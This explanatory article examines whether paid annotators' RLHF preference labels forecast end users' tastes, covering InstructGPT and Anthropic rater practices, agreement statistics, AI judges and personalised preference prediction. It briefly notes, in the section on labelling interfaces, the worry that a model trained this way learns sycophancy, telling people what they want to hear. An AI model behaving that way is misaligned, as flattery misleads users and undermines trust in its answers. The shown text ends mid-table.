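# Paid annotators' preference ratings as forecasts of other people's tastes

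## What a hired rater's label is, and the argument about it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments about which of its outputs are better. It became widely known with ChatGPT in late 2022, and developers still use it to shape a chatbot's tone, format and manner. Much of the judging is done by *hired raters*, people whom a company pays to compare outputs meant for someone else. Each comparison yields a *preference label*, a record that the rater judged one output better than another. The rater might choose by personal taste, by the company's policy, or by guessing what the eventual user would like. A guess can be wrong, and another person or a machine may guess better.

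### From two drafts to a trained chatbot

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a condolence note to a colleague whose father has died. The developer adds the request to its training material and has the model write two drafts. One is three plain sentences, and the other is three paragraphs with reflections on grief and an offer of help.

A rater who has never met the user now reads the request and both drafts, and picks the long one. The user would have picked the short one because the colleague hates fuss, but the request did not mention that. Raters often mark a scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers then commonly reduce to a winner and a loser, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). A draft can win without being good, as long as the rater prefers it to the other one.

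The developer cannot ask a person about every answer the chatbot might ever give, so it trains a second model, the *reward model*, to score answers in the raters' place. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built an early version of this step for simulated robots and Atari games. Their contractors got a task description of one or two sentences, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and typically chose between them in three to five seconds. For written answers the same formula gives the probability that a rater prefers draft A to draft B, where $r$ is the reward model's score:

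$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives about 73%, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make these probabilities fit the collected labels as closely as possible. The rater chose the long note, which pushes its score up and the short note's down.

In the last step, the chatbot writes many answers to many requests, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely. One stray label about a condolence note would hardly matter, but if raters tend to prefer long notes, the chatbot will tend to write long notes for everybody, including the user who wanted three sentences.

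Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that the human answered at random, which keeps the predicted probability of any choice below 95%. But a mistake here means a departure from the scores that best explain the raters' own choices, and the calculation does not include the user's preference.

RLHF is now one part of a longer training process that also includes tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics. Lambert describes the RLHF stage as largely about style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. These are the things a rater and a user are most likely to disagree about without either being factually wrong.

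### The argument and its premises

On the *forecast reading*, a hired rater's label estimates what the end user would prefer. An argument about the future of rating work builds on it:

1. A person's own judgment settles what that person prefers.
2. The hired rater is usually somebody else.
3. So the rater's label is an estimate, and it has an error rate.
4. A better estimator can beat any estimate.
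5. So demand for raters as estimators lasts only while they are the best value.

Premise 1 is a conceptual claim that liking is a *constitutive judgment*, one that makes something so instead of reporting it, much as parents' choice of a name makes it the child's name. A user who prefers the short draft does not work this out from further evidence. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question the premise in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, citing decades of behavioural research in which people answered questions without holding any settled view. Users' own ratings of a chatbot can also mislead its developer.

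Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, though some companies show ordinary users two answers and ask them to choose. An interface that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used in its early work falls between the two. The labeller held a conversation with the model and then chose between two replies. Labellers were judging answers to their own questions, but they came up with those questions on the job and may not have needed the answers for anything. Lambert says it is unresolved whether the writer of a prompt should also label the replies. The worry, which he traces to the researcher John Schulman, is that a model trained this way may learn sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear.

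The step to premise 3 is less secure than it looks, because a label from someone other than the user is an estimate of the user's taste only if somebody wants it for that purpose. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) separates several purposes that developers tend to conflate. Raters may extend the developer's judgments to new cases, as OpenAI's did for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They may supply evidence about facts or about what a community believes or prefers. Or they may act as a representative panel with some authority to decide how the system behaves, in which case they are not estimating anything. Choosing the long condolence note is a forecasting error only if the developer was trying to find out what the user would like. A developer that wanted raters to apply its house style might call the same label correct.

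If a rater's label is meant to predict other people's tastes, it can by definition be wrong, but the size of the error has to be measured. Collecting more labels tends to cancel out random mistakes, but not misunderstandings that raters share. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of workers who fail to recognise that a searcher is trying to reach a particular website. These workers give a search engine no credit for finding the site, and hiring more workers who share the misunderstanding does not correct the error.

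Premise 4 is also a modest conceptual claim. Raters, unlike the user, have no inherent authority on the user's taste, so another estimator could in principle outperform them unless their estimates were perfect, which nobody claims. The premise does not establish that a better estimator exists for any given task. The request doesn't include the user's reason for wanting a short note, so a machine reading the same request is no better placed than the rater to discover it. A model with access to the user's earlier messages might be, and so might a friend. Whether any of them forecasts better is an empirical question, and the answer can differ from task to task.

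Premise 5 concerns value for money, and is empirical once "best value" has a definite meaning for a buyer. Lambert puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt. The same judgment from an *AI judge*, a language model that produces labels in place of a person, costs less than a cent. Despite the price difference, Lambert reports that leading developers still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. This suggests that they think it is more accurate in the cases that matter to them, or that they are buying something besides estimates.

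The words "as estimators" also limit the conclusion. To show that a machine forecasts users' tastes better than raters do, we have to compare both sets of forecasts with choices some users actually made. By premise 1, no improvement in forecasting can supply those choices.

### Three kinds of label

A pathologist who labels a tumour malignant is estimating a fact about tissue. Further tests or the course of the disease may prove the label wrong, but the patient's opinion doesn't affect whether it is right. Expertise matters a great deal. If two pathologists disagree about the same tumour, at least one of them is mistaken.

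A rater who picks a draft on a user's behalf is also making an estimate, which is right if the user would choose the same draft. A lifetime of writing good condolence notes may help the rater only a little in predicting that choice. Two users can send the same request and want different drafts without either being mistaken, so a label that is right for one will be wrong for the other.

When the user picks the draft, the label is of a third kind, because the taste in question is the user's own. The user might click the wrong button or answer carelessly. But if premise 1 holds, an outsider cannot overrule the user's considered answer by pointing to better evidence about the drafts.

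In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) distinguish first-party from third-party labels. A *first-party label* of a need, taste or feeling comes from the person who has it, and a *third-party label* comes from anyone else, human or machine. Li and colleagues accept third-party labels for tasks with an objective answer, such as picking out the names in a text, and for spotting toxic comments, where the reactions of a variety of readers are part of what a developer wants to know. They object to third-party labels for private states such as emotions and opinions, which an outsider has to infer.

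Paid workers can give either first-party or third-party labels. Li and colleagues recruited 123 people through the crowdsourcing platform Connect and paid each $2.50 to submit their own social media posts and mark the emotions in them, which produced first-party labels. Other Connect workers, paid $2.00 a task, gave third-party labels by marking the emotions they thought the posts' writers had expressed.

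The condolence rater could also give either kind of label. Answering "Which of these would you rather send?" gives a first-party label about the rater's own taste, while answering "Which would the person who wrote this request choose?" gives a third-party label about the user's. A developer that asks raters the first question and then trains a chatbot for the general public is itself forecasting the public's taste, with the raters as its sample. Coyne similarly distinguishes raters who are good at detecting what a community thinks from raters who stand for the community because they are a representative sample of it. A developer relying on a representative sample should expect its raters to disagree, and would lose information by screening out the dissenters.

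Many instructions don't say whose standard raters should use. Coyne complains that much of the RLHF literature asks raters about qualities such as helpfulness without making this clear. A rater asked which condolence note is more "helpful" might judge by their own standard, the user's, the company's or the bereaved colleague's. Even the user can only guess which note would comfort the colleague, though they can decide which one they prefer to send.

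### Scoring labels against a gold set

To measure raters' error rate, a developer needs a *gold set*, a small collection of trusted labels to compare other labels with. Thomas and colleagues take the gold label from the person who had the need, whom they call "the single best judge", and count any third-party label that differs from it as an error. Coyne uses "gold-standard" for labels that the system's designers supply. The two are easy to confuse, and a rater could do well on one and badly on the other. From here on, "gold set" means a set of first-party labels unless otherwise stated.

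The simplest score is the *agreement rate*, the share of items on which two sources give the same label. Its meaning depends on which sources are compared. Three raters who all choose the long condolence note agree perfectly, even though all three have misjudged the user. Thomas and colleagues similarly point out that if a model matches human labels 80% of the time, the remaining 20% may be errors by the model, the humans or both.

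Agreement can also arise by luck. *Cohen's kappa*, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. In the form given in *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification*, it is

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect by chance, given how often each source uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and negative values mean less agreement than chance would produce. Take 100 invented requests for condolence notes, each with a short and a long draft, for which both a rater and the user have chosen:

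| | User chose short | User chose long | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater chose short | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Rater chose long | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 requests, an agreement rate of 70%. By chance, both would choose "short" in 0.60 × 0.70 = 42% of cases and both "long" in 0.40 × 0.30 = 12%, so $P_e$ is 54%. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. Researchers commonly regard 0.6 or more as substantial agreement. *An Active Learning Approach for Rapid Characterization of Endothelial Cells*, a study of cells in human tumours, repeats this convention but warns that interpreting kappa depends on how common each label is.

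If a different rater picks the short draft every time without reading the request, the agreement rate is still 70%, because 70 of the users wanted the short draft. Chance agreement is also 70%, so kappa falls to zero.

That result depends on how the analyst names the options. Suppose they are labeled "draft A" and "draft B", and the short note is draft A half the time. Chance agreement is then about 50%, and the rater who always picks the short note gets a kappa of (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.40. The rater can get this score by knowing which kind of note is more popular, without knowing anything about the person who asked.

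## InstructGPT: whose preferences the raters were asked to express

A developer shows what it wants from its raters by whom it hires, what it tells them and how it checks their work. OpenAI documented all of this for InstructGPT, which it built from its GPT-3 language model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes instructions that told raters to work out what the user wanted, and a screening test that favoured candidates who agreed with OpenAI's researchers. A rater can meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

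### Forty contractors and a soft threshold

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, meaning any that could provoke strong negative feelings, and ranked several answers to the same prompt by overall quality. The researchers labelled the same material and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7, and listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

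The researchers set soft thresholds of 75% agreement on both the flags and the rankings and an average grade of 6 for the written answers, and made the final choice subjectively. None of the four criteria measured whether a candidate could tell what the writer of a prompt wanted. A candidate who was good at this could have failed the ranking test if users and researchers wanted different things.

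OpenAI's customers wrote about 80% of the prompts in the reward model's training set (26,584 out of 33,207), and contractors wrote the rest. For each prompt, a contractor ranked four to nine answers, which yields 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons. To save money, OpenAI usually had only one contractor judge each comparison.

### What the instructions asked for

OpenAI came close to asking its contractors to forecast users' preferences. It told them to work out as best they could what the writer of each prompt wanted, and to skip any prompt whose task was very unclear. The instruction sheet for the final evaluations defines a helpful answer as one that follows the user's intention, even when the user words the question badly.

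Other instructions on the sheet are closer to company rules. One discourages overly long or rambling answers, which would probably count against the three-paragraph condolence note regardless of what the user thought of it. Another puts truthfulness and harmlessness ahead of helpfulness for most tasks, whereas during training OpenAI had told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first. The correct label for a pair of answers could therefore change between the two stages even if the user's taste stayed the same.

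Under the instruction sheet, raters decide borderline cases by asking which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant helping them with the task. The standard then becomes the rater's own preference in an imagined situation. A rater who likes long letters could follow this rule and still pick the draft that the user would reject.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the contractors had not written the customers' prompts and might misread what the writers intended. The contractors also couldn't see where an answer would appear. Some customers were building products for other people, whose interests could conflict with their own. For example, a company might want a chatbot that keeps people on its platform for as long as possible, which those people might not want. For a time, OpenAI asked contractors whether an answer was potentially harmful, but it dropped the question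 because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the answer.

An instruction can call for a forecast much more directly. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has an AI judge read a Reddit question and two answers and "predict which answer readers are more likely to upvote". This specifies whose taste matters, and the prediction can be checked against those readers' votes. OpenAI instead measured InstructGPT's success mainly by how often its own contractors preferred the model's answers.

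### How often the raters agreed

The contractors who supplied the training labels agreed with one another 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time. A second group, which OpenAI hired from the same vendors without the screening test, produced no training data. Its members agreed with one another 77.3 ± 1.3% of the time. Screening contractors for agreement with the researchers evidently didn't guarantee that they would agree more with one another.

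Ouyang and colleagues consider these rates quite high for such a complex task, and note that researchers in an earlier study of text summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If the order of the two answers is arbitrary and there are no ties, chance agreement is 50%, and the two groups' rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. Both are below 0.6, the threshold for substantial agreement.

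Disagreement among the contractors also limits how well anyone can forecast a contractor's choice. The *majority share* is the share of people who prefer the more popular of two options. A forecaster who doesn't know which person will answer can't do better than always naming the more popular option, which gives an expected accuracy equal to the majority share.

An agreement rate of about 73% is compatible with a range of average majority shares, and that share is the highest accuracy a forecaster of these contractors' choices can reach. If 84% of contractors prefer the more popular answer in every pair, two contractors chosen at random will agree about 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²). They will also agree about 73% of the time if the contractors are unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the other 55%, but the average majority share is then only about 73%. The limit for forecasting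 these contractors probably lies between 73% and 84%.

OpenAI's reward models came close to the bottom of that range. The researchers divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the labels from four, and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each group. The models predicted the choices of contractors they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the left-out contractors with 69.6%. Contractors agreed with each other about 72.6% of the time. These numbers may come from different samples, but they suggest that a 2022 reward model could predict an unfamiliar contractor's choices almost as well as a fellow contractor could.

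Testing on the left-out contractors measures how well the reward model predicts new raters, but not how well it predicts users. If most of the contractors liked longer condolence notes than users did, a reward model could learn that bias from four groups and predict the fifth more accurately because of it. The second, unscreened group of contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, which makes it less likely that the model had merely learned the quirks of the people who trained it. Ouyang and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need further study.

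### OpenAI's answer about whose preferences they were

One section of the paper discusses whom the researchers were aligning InstructGPT to. It names more than one group, starting with the contractors. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American, and about three quarters were under 35.

Ouyang and colleagues next name themselves: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They explain that they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They add that these preferences were also, by proxy, those of OpenAI.

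Customers also had an influence, because their prompts determined which tasks the model practised. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees, so they were not a cross-section of the public. The researchers do not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences.

The statement about the researchers' preferences is therefore one of several caveats, and the contractors were also told to infer what the user wanted. The most natural reading is that OpenAI decided what would count as serving the user, and the contractors estimated what the user wanted within those limits. Their labels were partly forecasts of what users wanted and partly forecasts of what OpenAI wanted, and a single ranking does not show how much it reflects each.

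### Anthropic's looser instructions

A month later, Anthropic published a paper in which raters had more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain that they wanted to test a training method rather than define "helpful" and "harmless", so they mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". In one set of conversations, the workers asked for help and chose the more helpful reply. In another, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply.

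Anthropic recruited US-based workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and later added others from Upwork. The researchers picked out the most prolific workers, roughly 20 people who had produced about 80% of the data, rather than testing everyone. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also be good judges of replies. They did not filter workers by agreement, and hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be as good a use of money as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset, although so few people had produced most of the data.

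Anthropic told its workers that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward only replies that were both helpful and honest. It also kept in touch with selected workers through a Slack channel. Even so, workers often preferred replies with web links that did not work.

When the researchers later labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time. OpenAI's 72.6% measures agreement among raters, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but Bai and colleagues call their own figure poor. Their largest preference model (Anthropic's name for a reward model) agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned from crowdworkers' labels. This may be because a model trained on many people's choices does not reproduce some of their individual mistakes. The gap was small and the researchers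 suspected that the sample was poor, so this is weak evidence that a model can match a developer's choices better than raters can.

Bai and colleagues also say that, within the range of scores they tested, the preference model's scores should predict which answers users will prefer, provided that the crowdworkers represent those users well. The paper's own preference tests used crowdworkers and hired writers, so they don't show whether the crowdworkers do.

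### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne treats InstructGPT as a case of *extension*, in which raters apply the designers' judgment to new cases, so designers can overrule a label they disagree with. Coyne treats Anthropic's project as a case of *evidence*, in which such a disagreement gives designers some reason to change their minds, because raters may know something they don't about the facts or about a community's preferences.

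A third possibility is that raters have *authority*, like a "mini-legislature". Their decision gives the designers a reason to follow it even if the designers think it mistaken, much as a government that loses an election has a reason to leave office whether or not the voters chose wisely.

A rating read as a forecast is evidence about preferences. Coyne mostly means a community's preferences, but the condolence rater has to satisfy one user. A rater who knows exactly what most people like will still misjudge what a user with unusual taste wants.

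Coyne argues that each role calls for a different way of running the work:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about preferences | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing raters | People likely to answer as the designers would | People with relevant expertise | A representative sample, or people who are good at sensing others' tastes | A random or representative sample |
| Instructing them | Ask what fits company policy | Ask what is true, given what the rater knows | Ask what the community would think | Ask what the system should be allowed to do |
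| Checking their work | Compare with the designers' labels, or raters with one another | Compare raters with one another | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement among raters | Use neither the designers' labels nor agreement among raters |
| Combining their labels | A single winner is usually enough | A single winner is usually enough | Keep the share of raters on each side | Decide what would be fair, perhaps starting from majority rule |

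Suppose ten raters judge the two condolence notes, and six choose the long one. Under extension, the other four have probably misread the company's policy, and the developer can record a win for the long note. If the raters are a sample of the public, the result is the 60–40 split, and recording only a win loses part of that information. Under authority, the six may have won the vote, but the developer should also check whether the same four people lose every time.

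For evidence about preferences, Coyne's advice still allows a gold set of users' own choices, the natural way to check a rater who claims to know what users like.

Neither company's project fits its category neatly. Coyne objects that OpenAI asked candidates which groups' sensitivities they could recognise, which makes more sense if raters are sources of evidence, and that Anthropic's Slack channel let the designers' opinions influence judgments that were supposed to be independent. The complaint that instructions don't say whose standard to use also covers OpenAI's request for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers. This is a little harsh on the request for helpfulness, since the same sheet ties it to the user's intention. The complaint is fairer when applied to the rule for borderline cases, which appeals to what the rater would rather receive.

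Coyne thinks developers usually can't combine extension with evidence, because raters would be aiming at two standards at once. An exception is when the designers themselves want to follow someone else's judgment. If OpenAI's policy is to give users what they want, a contractor extends that policy by predicting what users want, and OpenAI should select contractors who do this well. Selecting them for agreement with researchers only makes sense if the researchers also predict users well.

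Coyne classifies projects from 2019 to 2024, and the justifications in such papers are often partial or missing. These projects are a poor guide to the instructions raters get now that the companies involved have far larger businesses and many more users to please.

### Labels that are not forecasts of users

Raters, then, sometimes apply the developer's policy instead of predicting a user's taste, which is a good objection to treating every preference label as a forecast.

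Using labels to extend the developer's judgment does less to protect the raters' jobs, because each label is still an estimate, now of what the developer would have said. The developer can decide what it wants, but raters can misread it, and a model that misreads it less often can replace them. OpenAI's threshold allowed a contractor to differ from the researchers on a quarter of the comparisons, which leaves plenty of room for improvement. Anthropic soon tried replacing part of the raters' work. *Constitutional AI* (2022) kept human labels for helpfulness but had a model judge harmlessness, using principles that the designers had chosen.

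A developer's preferences may even be easier for a machine to forecast than a user's, because the developer can write down its policy, add examples and answer questions about hard cases. The user who asked for a condolence note, by contrast, didn't mention that the colleague hates fuss.

Coyne would let the developer decide many of the disputed cases. Whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral has no objectively correct answer, and the company has a claim to decide because it owns the product and its reputation is at stake. Since RLHF deals largely with style, many labels would then be forecasts of the company's preferences instead of the user's. But Coyne also allows that raters may know things about customers' preferences that the designers don't. If the company wants a tone its customers will like, its raters are again forecasting users' preferences.

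Raters' authority poses a more serious challenge. If a panel of raters is entitled to decide how a chatbot handles a political controversy, a model that predicts their decision has not made it for them, just as a poll that predicted every election perfectly would not give anyone the right to cancel the vote. Better forecasts cannot replace raters in this role, because the developer is not paying them for accuracy.

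Few hired raters are likely to have that standing. Coyne considers the usual philosophical grounds for giving some people authority over others, including consent, fairness, usefulness in achieving some end and democratic representation, and finds that none of them gives a lone annotator any authority. A group of annotators could acquire it if they were a random or representative sample of the population, though the developer would probably also have to agree to be bound by their decisions.

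OpenAI's contractors met neither condition. The researchers screened them for agreement with the researchers' own judgments, usually had only one contractor label each comparison, and wrote that the group was clearly not representative of the people who would use the models or be affected by them. Anthropic drew most of its data from a small number of prolific American workers. Its researchers wrote that researchers alone should not decide how deployed systems behave, and suggested that an independent organisation might collect preference data with input from a wider range of people.

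A company could also claim to have handed a decision to the public while keeping control of it. Coyne warns that this can make the raters seem responsible for a system's harms when the designers are still mostly responsible. A contractor who has to follow the researchers' idea of a good answer to keep the job cannot overrule them.

Even a panel with real authority might involve some forecasting. One of Coyne's examples of the authority model is "jury learning", a 2022 method that models each person who labelled a dataset and lets the operator choose which people or groups should determine the result, and in what proportions. The operator can then get simulated votes on a comment that none of the jurors has read. These votes are forecasts of how those people would vote, and they can be wrong. Whether they carry any of the jurors' authority depends on whether the jurors, or the public they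 represent, agreed to let a model's predictions count as votes on their behalf.

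## AI judges of chatbot answers: scored against raters and against users

OpenAI's 2022 reward models could predict a contractor's choices only after training on many thousands of comparisons by other contractors. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, didn't need that training. A developer could show it a request and two answers and ask which was better. Researchers soon checked its choices against people's, and AI judges became a standard tool for evaluating chatbots. But most of the early checks compared GPT-4's choices with those of people who had no use for the answers, so they are poor evidence of whether it forecasts users' tastes better than a hired rater does.

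### The studies of 2023

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on subjects from creative writing to mathematics, and collected answers from six language models. Several AI judges and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then compared the answers. Because AI judges often favour whichever answer comes first, the researchers showed them each pair twice, with the order swapped, and counted a win only if the judge chose the same answer both times.

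On the opening questions, with ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Excluding ties removes about a third of the GPT-4 comparisons. With ties counted, the figures drop to 66% and 63%. On the follow-up questions, also with ties counted, people agreed with each other 67% of the time and with GPT-4 66% of the time.

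Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two models, from about 70% when they were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was much better, so the 85% is partly due to easy cases. A rater choosing between two drafts from the same chatbot probably sees fewer easy cases.

This part of the study had no users, because the researchers made up the questions. When a labeller's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the labeller GPT-4's explanation. Labellers called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. This fits the idea that they were estimating something, since people don't usually give up a taste because of a good argument. But they may just have deferred to a confident explanation.

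The study's other data came from users of the website Chatbot Arena, who typed their own questions, read answers from two unnamed chatbots and voted for one. Their votes are first-party labels. In a sample of 3,000 votes, GPT-4 agreed with the user 87% of the time when both named a winner. With ties counted, agreement was 64%, compared with 33% for random choice. Nobody asked hired raters to judge the same answers, so we can't tell whether they would have matched the users more or less often than GPT-4 did. Some users may also have asked questions just to test the chatbots, and even sincere votes can mislead a developer.

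In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated raters from different prompts and OpenAI models so that researchers could try out training methods cheaply. For comparison, they recruited crowdworkers on Mechanical Turk, keeping the 16 of 34 candidates who agreed with the researchers' own labels more than 70% of the time. The simulated raters matched the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of comparisons, another crowdworker matched it on 66%, and one GPT-4 prompt matched it on 68%. A thousand labels cost $12 from the simulated raters and $300 from the crowdworkers.

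The same researchers also trained chatbots on the two kinds of label and had crowdworkers compare their answers with an older OpenAI model's. The chatbot trained on crowdworkers' labels won 55% of comparisons, the one trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the chatbot they had started from won 44%. GPT-4's labels were therefore less useful than their agreement rate suggested, at least for pleasing crowdworkers. But the chatbot trained on crowdworkers' labels had an advantage because it had learned the tastes of the kind of people who judged it, and the test didn't measure whether users would also have preferred it.

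Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also compared finished systems in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) follows the same steps as RLHF but takes the preference labels from a language model. They found that it performed about as well as RLHF on summaries, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. It beat a baseline trained only on example answers even when the labelling model was an exact copy of the model they were about to train, so the labelling model did not have to be the more capable of the two. This is good evidence that AI labels can replace raters' labels in training, but it doesn't establish that either set matched what users wanted, since two sets of labels can be equally useful while both are just as far from users' tastes.

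### What a rater's label can hide

Suppose a rater picks the draft the user wants 70% of the time, while model M does so 80% of the time and its mistakes are unrelated to the rater's. Because there are only two drafts, M and the rater agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.7 = 56%) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.3 = 6%), so M scores only 62% against the rater's labels.

Model C copies the rater's choice 90% of the time and departs from it at random in the other 10%, so it scores 90% against the rater's labels. But it matches the user only 66% of the time, either by copying a correct label (0.9 × 0.7 = 63%) or by departing from a wrong one (0.1 × 0.3 = 3%). A developer who treats the rater's labels as the truth would choose C, even though it is worse at predicting the user's choice than both M and the rater.

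| Forecaster | Matches the rater | Matches the user |
|---|---|---|
| A second rater, as accurate as the first | 58% | 70% |
| Model M | 62% | 80% |
| Model C | 90% | 66% |
| A perfect forecaster of the user | 70% | 100% |

Even the perfect forecaster loses to C on the rater's labels, because every one of the rater's mistakes counts against it.

A fairer test compares the model with a second rater, as Zheng and colleagues did. In this test M comes out ahead, by 62% to 58%. If everybody's mistakes are independent, accuracy can also be estimated from agreement rates. Two graduate students who agree 81% of the time would each be right about 89% of the time, and GPT-4, which agreed with them 85% of the time in 2023, would be right about 94% of the time.

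Raters and AI judges may not make their errors independently. People who come from similar backgrounds and read the same instructions are likely to make some of the same mistakes, and a language model trained on text and ratings from similar people may make them too. Agreement rates alone can't show how often this happens. Measuring it requires labels from the users themselves, which researchers at Bing had for web searches.

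### What averaging can and cannot fix

If three raters each match the user 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, their majority vote matches the user 78.4% of the time. That total combines the cases where all three match (34.3%) and where exactly two do (44.1%). Five raters reach 83.7%, and a large enough panel would come close to 100%.

Now suppose that every rater makes the same mistake on 20% of requests, perhaps because they all overrate long condolence notes. On the other 80%, each rater is right 87.5% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Each rater still matches the user on 70% of requests overall, but a majority vote of three matches the user on only 76.6%, and no panel of any size can exceed 80%.

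These raters also look more reliable than they are. Two of them agree 82.5% of the time, compared with 58% for the raters whose mistakes were all independent. The 81% agreement that Zheng and colleagues found could therefore come from people who are right 89% of the time and make independent mistakes, or from people who are right 70% of the time and share many of their mistakes.

A model trained on such raters' labels might learn their shared habits without their random slips. In this example it would match users' choices 80% of the time, ten points better than any of the raters, without ever having seen a user's choice. It would match any one rater's labels 90% of the time. But it would still get wrong every request that all the raters get wrong, and further training on their labels wouldn't help.

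*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) repeats a common description of human feedback as "high-noise, low-bias" and AI feedback as the opposite. If the aim is to please users, this description understates raters' bias, because the mistakes raters share show up as bias only when their labels are compared with users' choices, not when the labels themselves are the standard.

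Researchers still use agreement between annotators as evidence for AI judges. Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026), in *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, had language models play both a customer with a given personality and an assistant that books hotels and restaurants. AI judges then picked which version of the assistant the customer would find more satisfying. On 175 pairs, human annotators agreed with the judges 59.0% of the time and with each other 47.4% of the time. The researchers take this as support for the judges, while noting that no real user rated the conversations. Because the customer was a program, no first-party label was possible.

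### When users want different drafts

In the examples so far, each request comes from one user who prefers one draft. In practice, many people send nearly the same request and want different things. Suppose 65% of them prefer the short condolence note, 35% prefer the long one, and nothing in the request shows which group a person belongs to. A forecast made without information about the individual can then score at most 65% on average, which is the majority share.

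A rater drawn from the same population, who chooses by personal taste, does much worse. The rater and a randomly chosen user both prefer the short note 42% of the time and both prefer the long one 12% of the time, so the rater's label matches the user's choice only about 54.5% of the time. A majority vote of three such raters matches it 56.5% of the time, and larger panels slowly approach 65%. A machine that has learned only which note is more popular therefore beats a single rater by about ten points. This may partly explain why AI judges agree with people more often than people agree with each other.

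Real requests usually contain clues about their writers. For example, someone who writes three curt lines may want a curt note. A forecaster who uses such clues can be right more often than one who always predicts the majority's preference, but how much more often depends on how informative the clues are.

*Diverging Preferences* examines cases in existing datasets where annotators disagreed about which response was better. It sorts the causes into ten categories under four headings: underspecified tasks, response style, refusals and errors. Only the last heading covers mistakes in the ordinary sense. If a request for a note doesn't specify a length, two annotators can assume different lengths, and each of their labels will be right for some users.

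A reward model's scores should distinguish a split among annotators from a consensus. In the formula that converts scores into probabilities, a 65% preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.6 points and a 95% preference to a lead of about 2.9. *Diverging Preferences* found that standard reward models fail to make this distinction and tend to favour one response heavily even when annotators were divided. Such a model can still have good accuracy, because it may pick the more popular response. But in training, it pushes the chatbot towards that response as if almost everybody preferred it.

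### Forecasting one person's choices

A forecaster needs information about the person to beat the majority share. *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could infer a person's standards from a few of their earlier choices. Thirty-two professional annotators from an in-house team saw conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, each with two possible replies. For helpfulness and again for harmlessness, 21 annotators each made 100 choices between reply A, reply B and "neutral", which gave 4,200 judgments. Afterwards the annotators watched recordings of their screen activity and explained their choices aloud.

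The researchers set aside 60 of each annotator's 100 choices as a test. They drew one, two, four or eight examples from the remaining 40, sometimes adding the spoken explanations or a log of mouse movements and clicks. They gave these to four language models released in 2024 and 2025 and asked each to predict the annotator's 60 test choices.

| Prediction method | Correct on harmlessness | Correct on helpfulness |
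|---|---|---|
| Random choice among three labels | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| AI judge with no examples | 45.2% | 49.6% |
| AI judge with the person's own examples, average of all set-ups | 48.0% | 51.0% |
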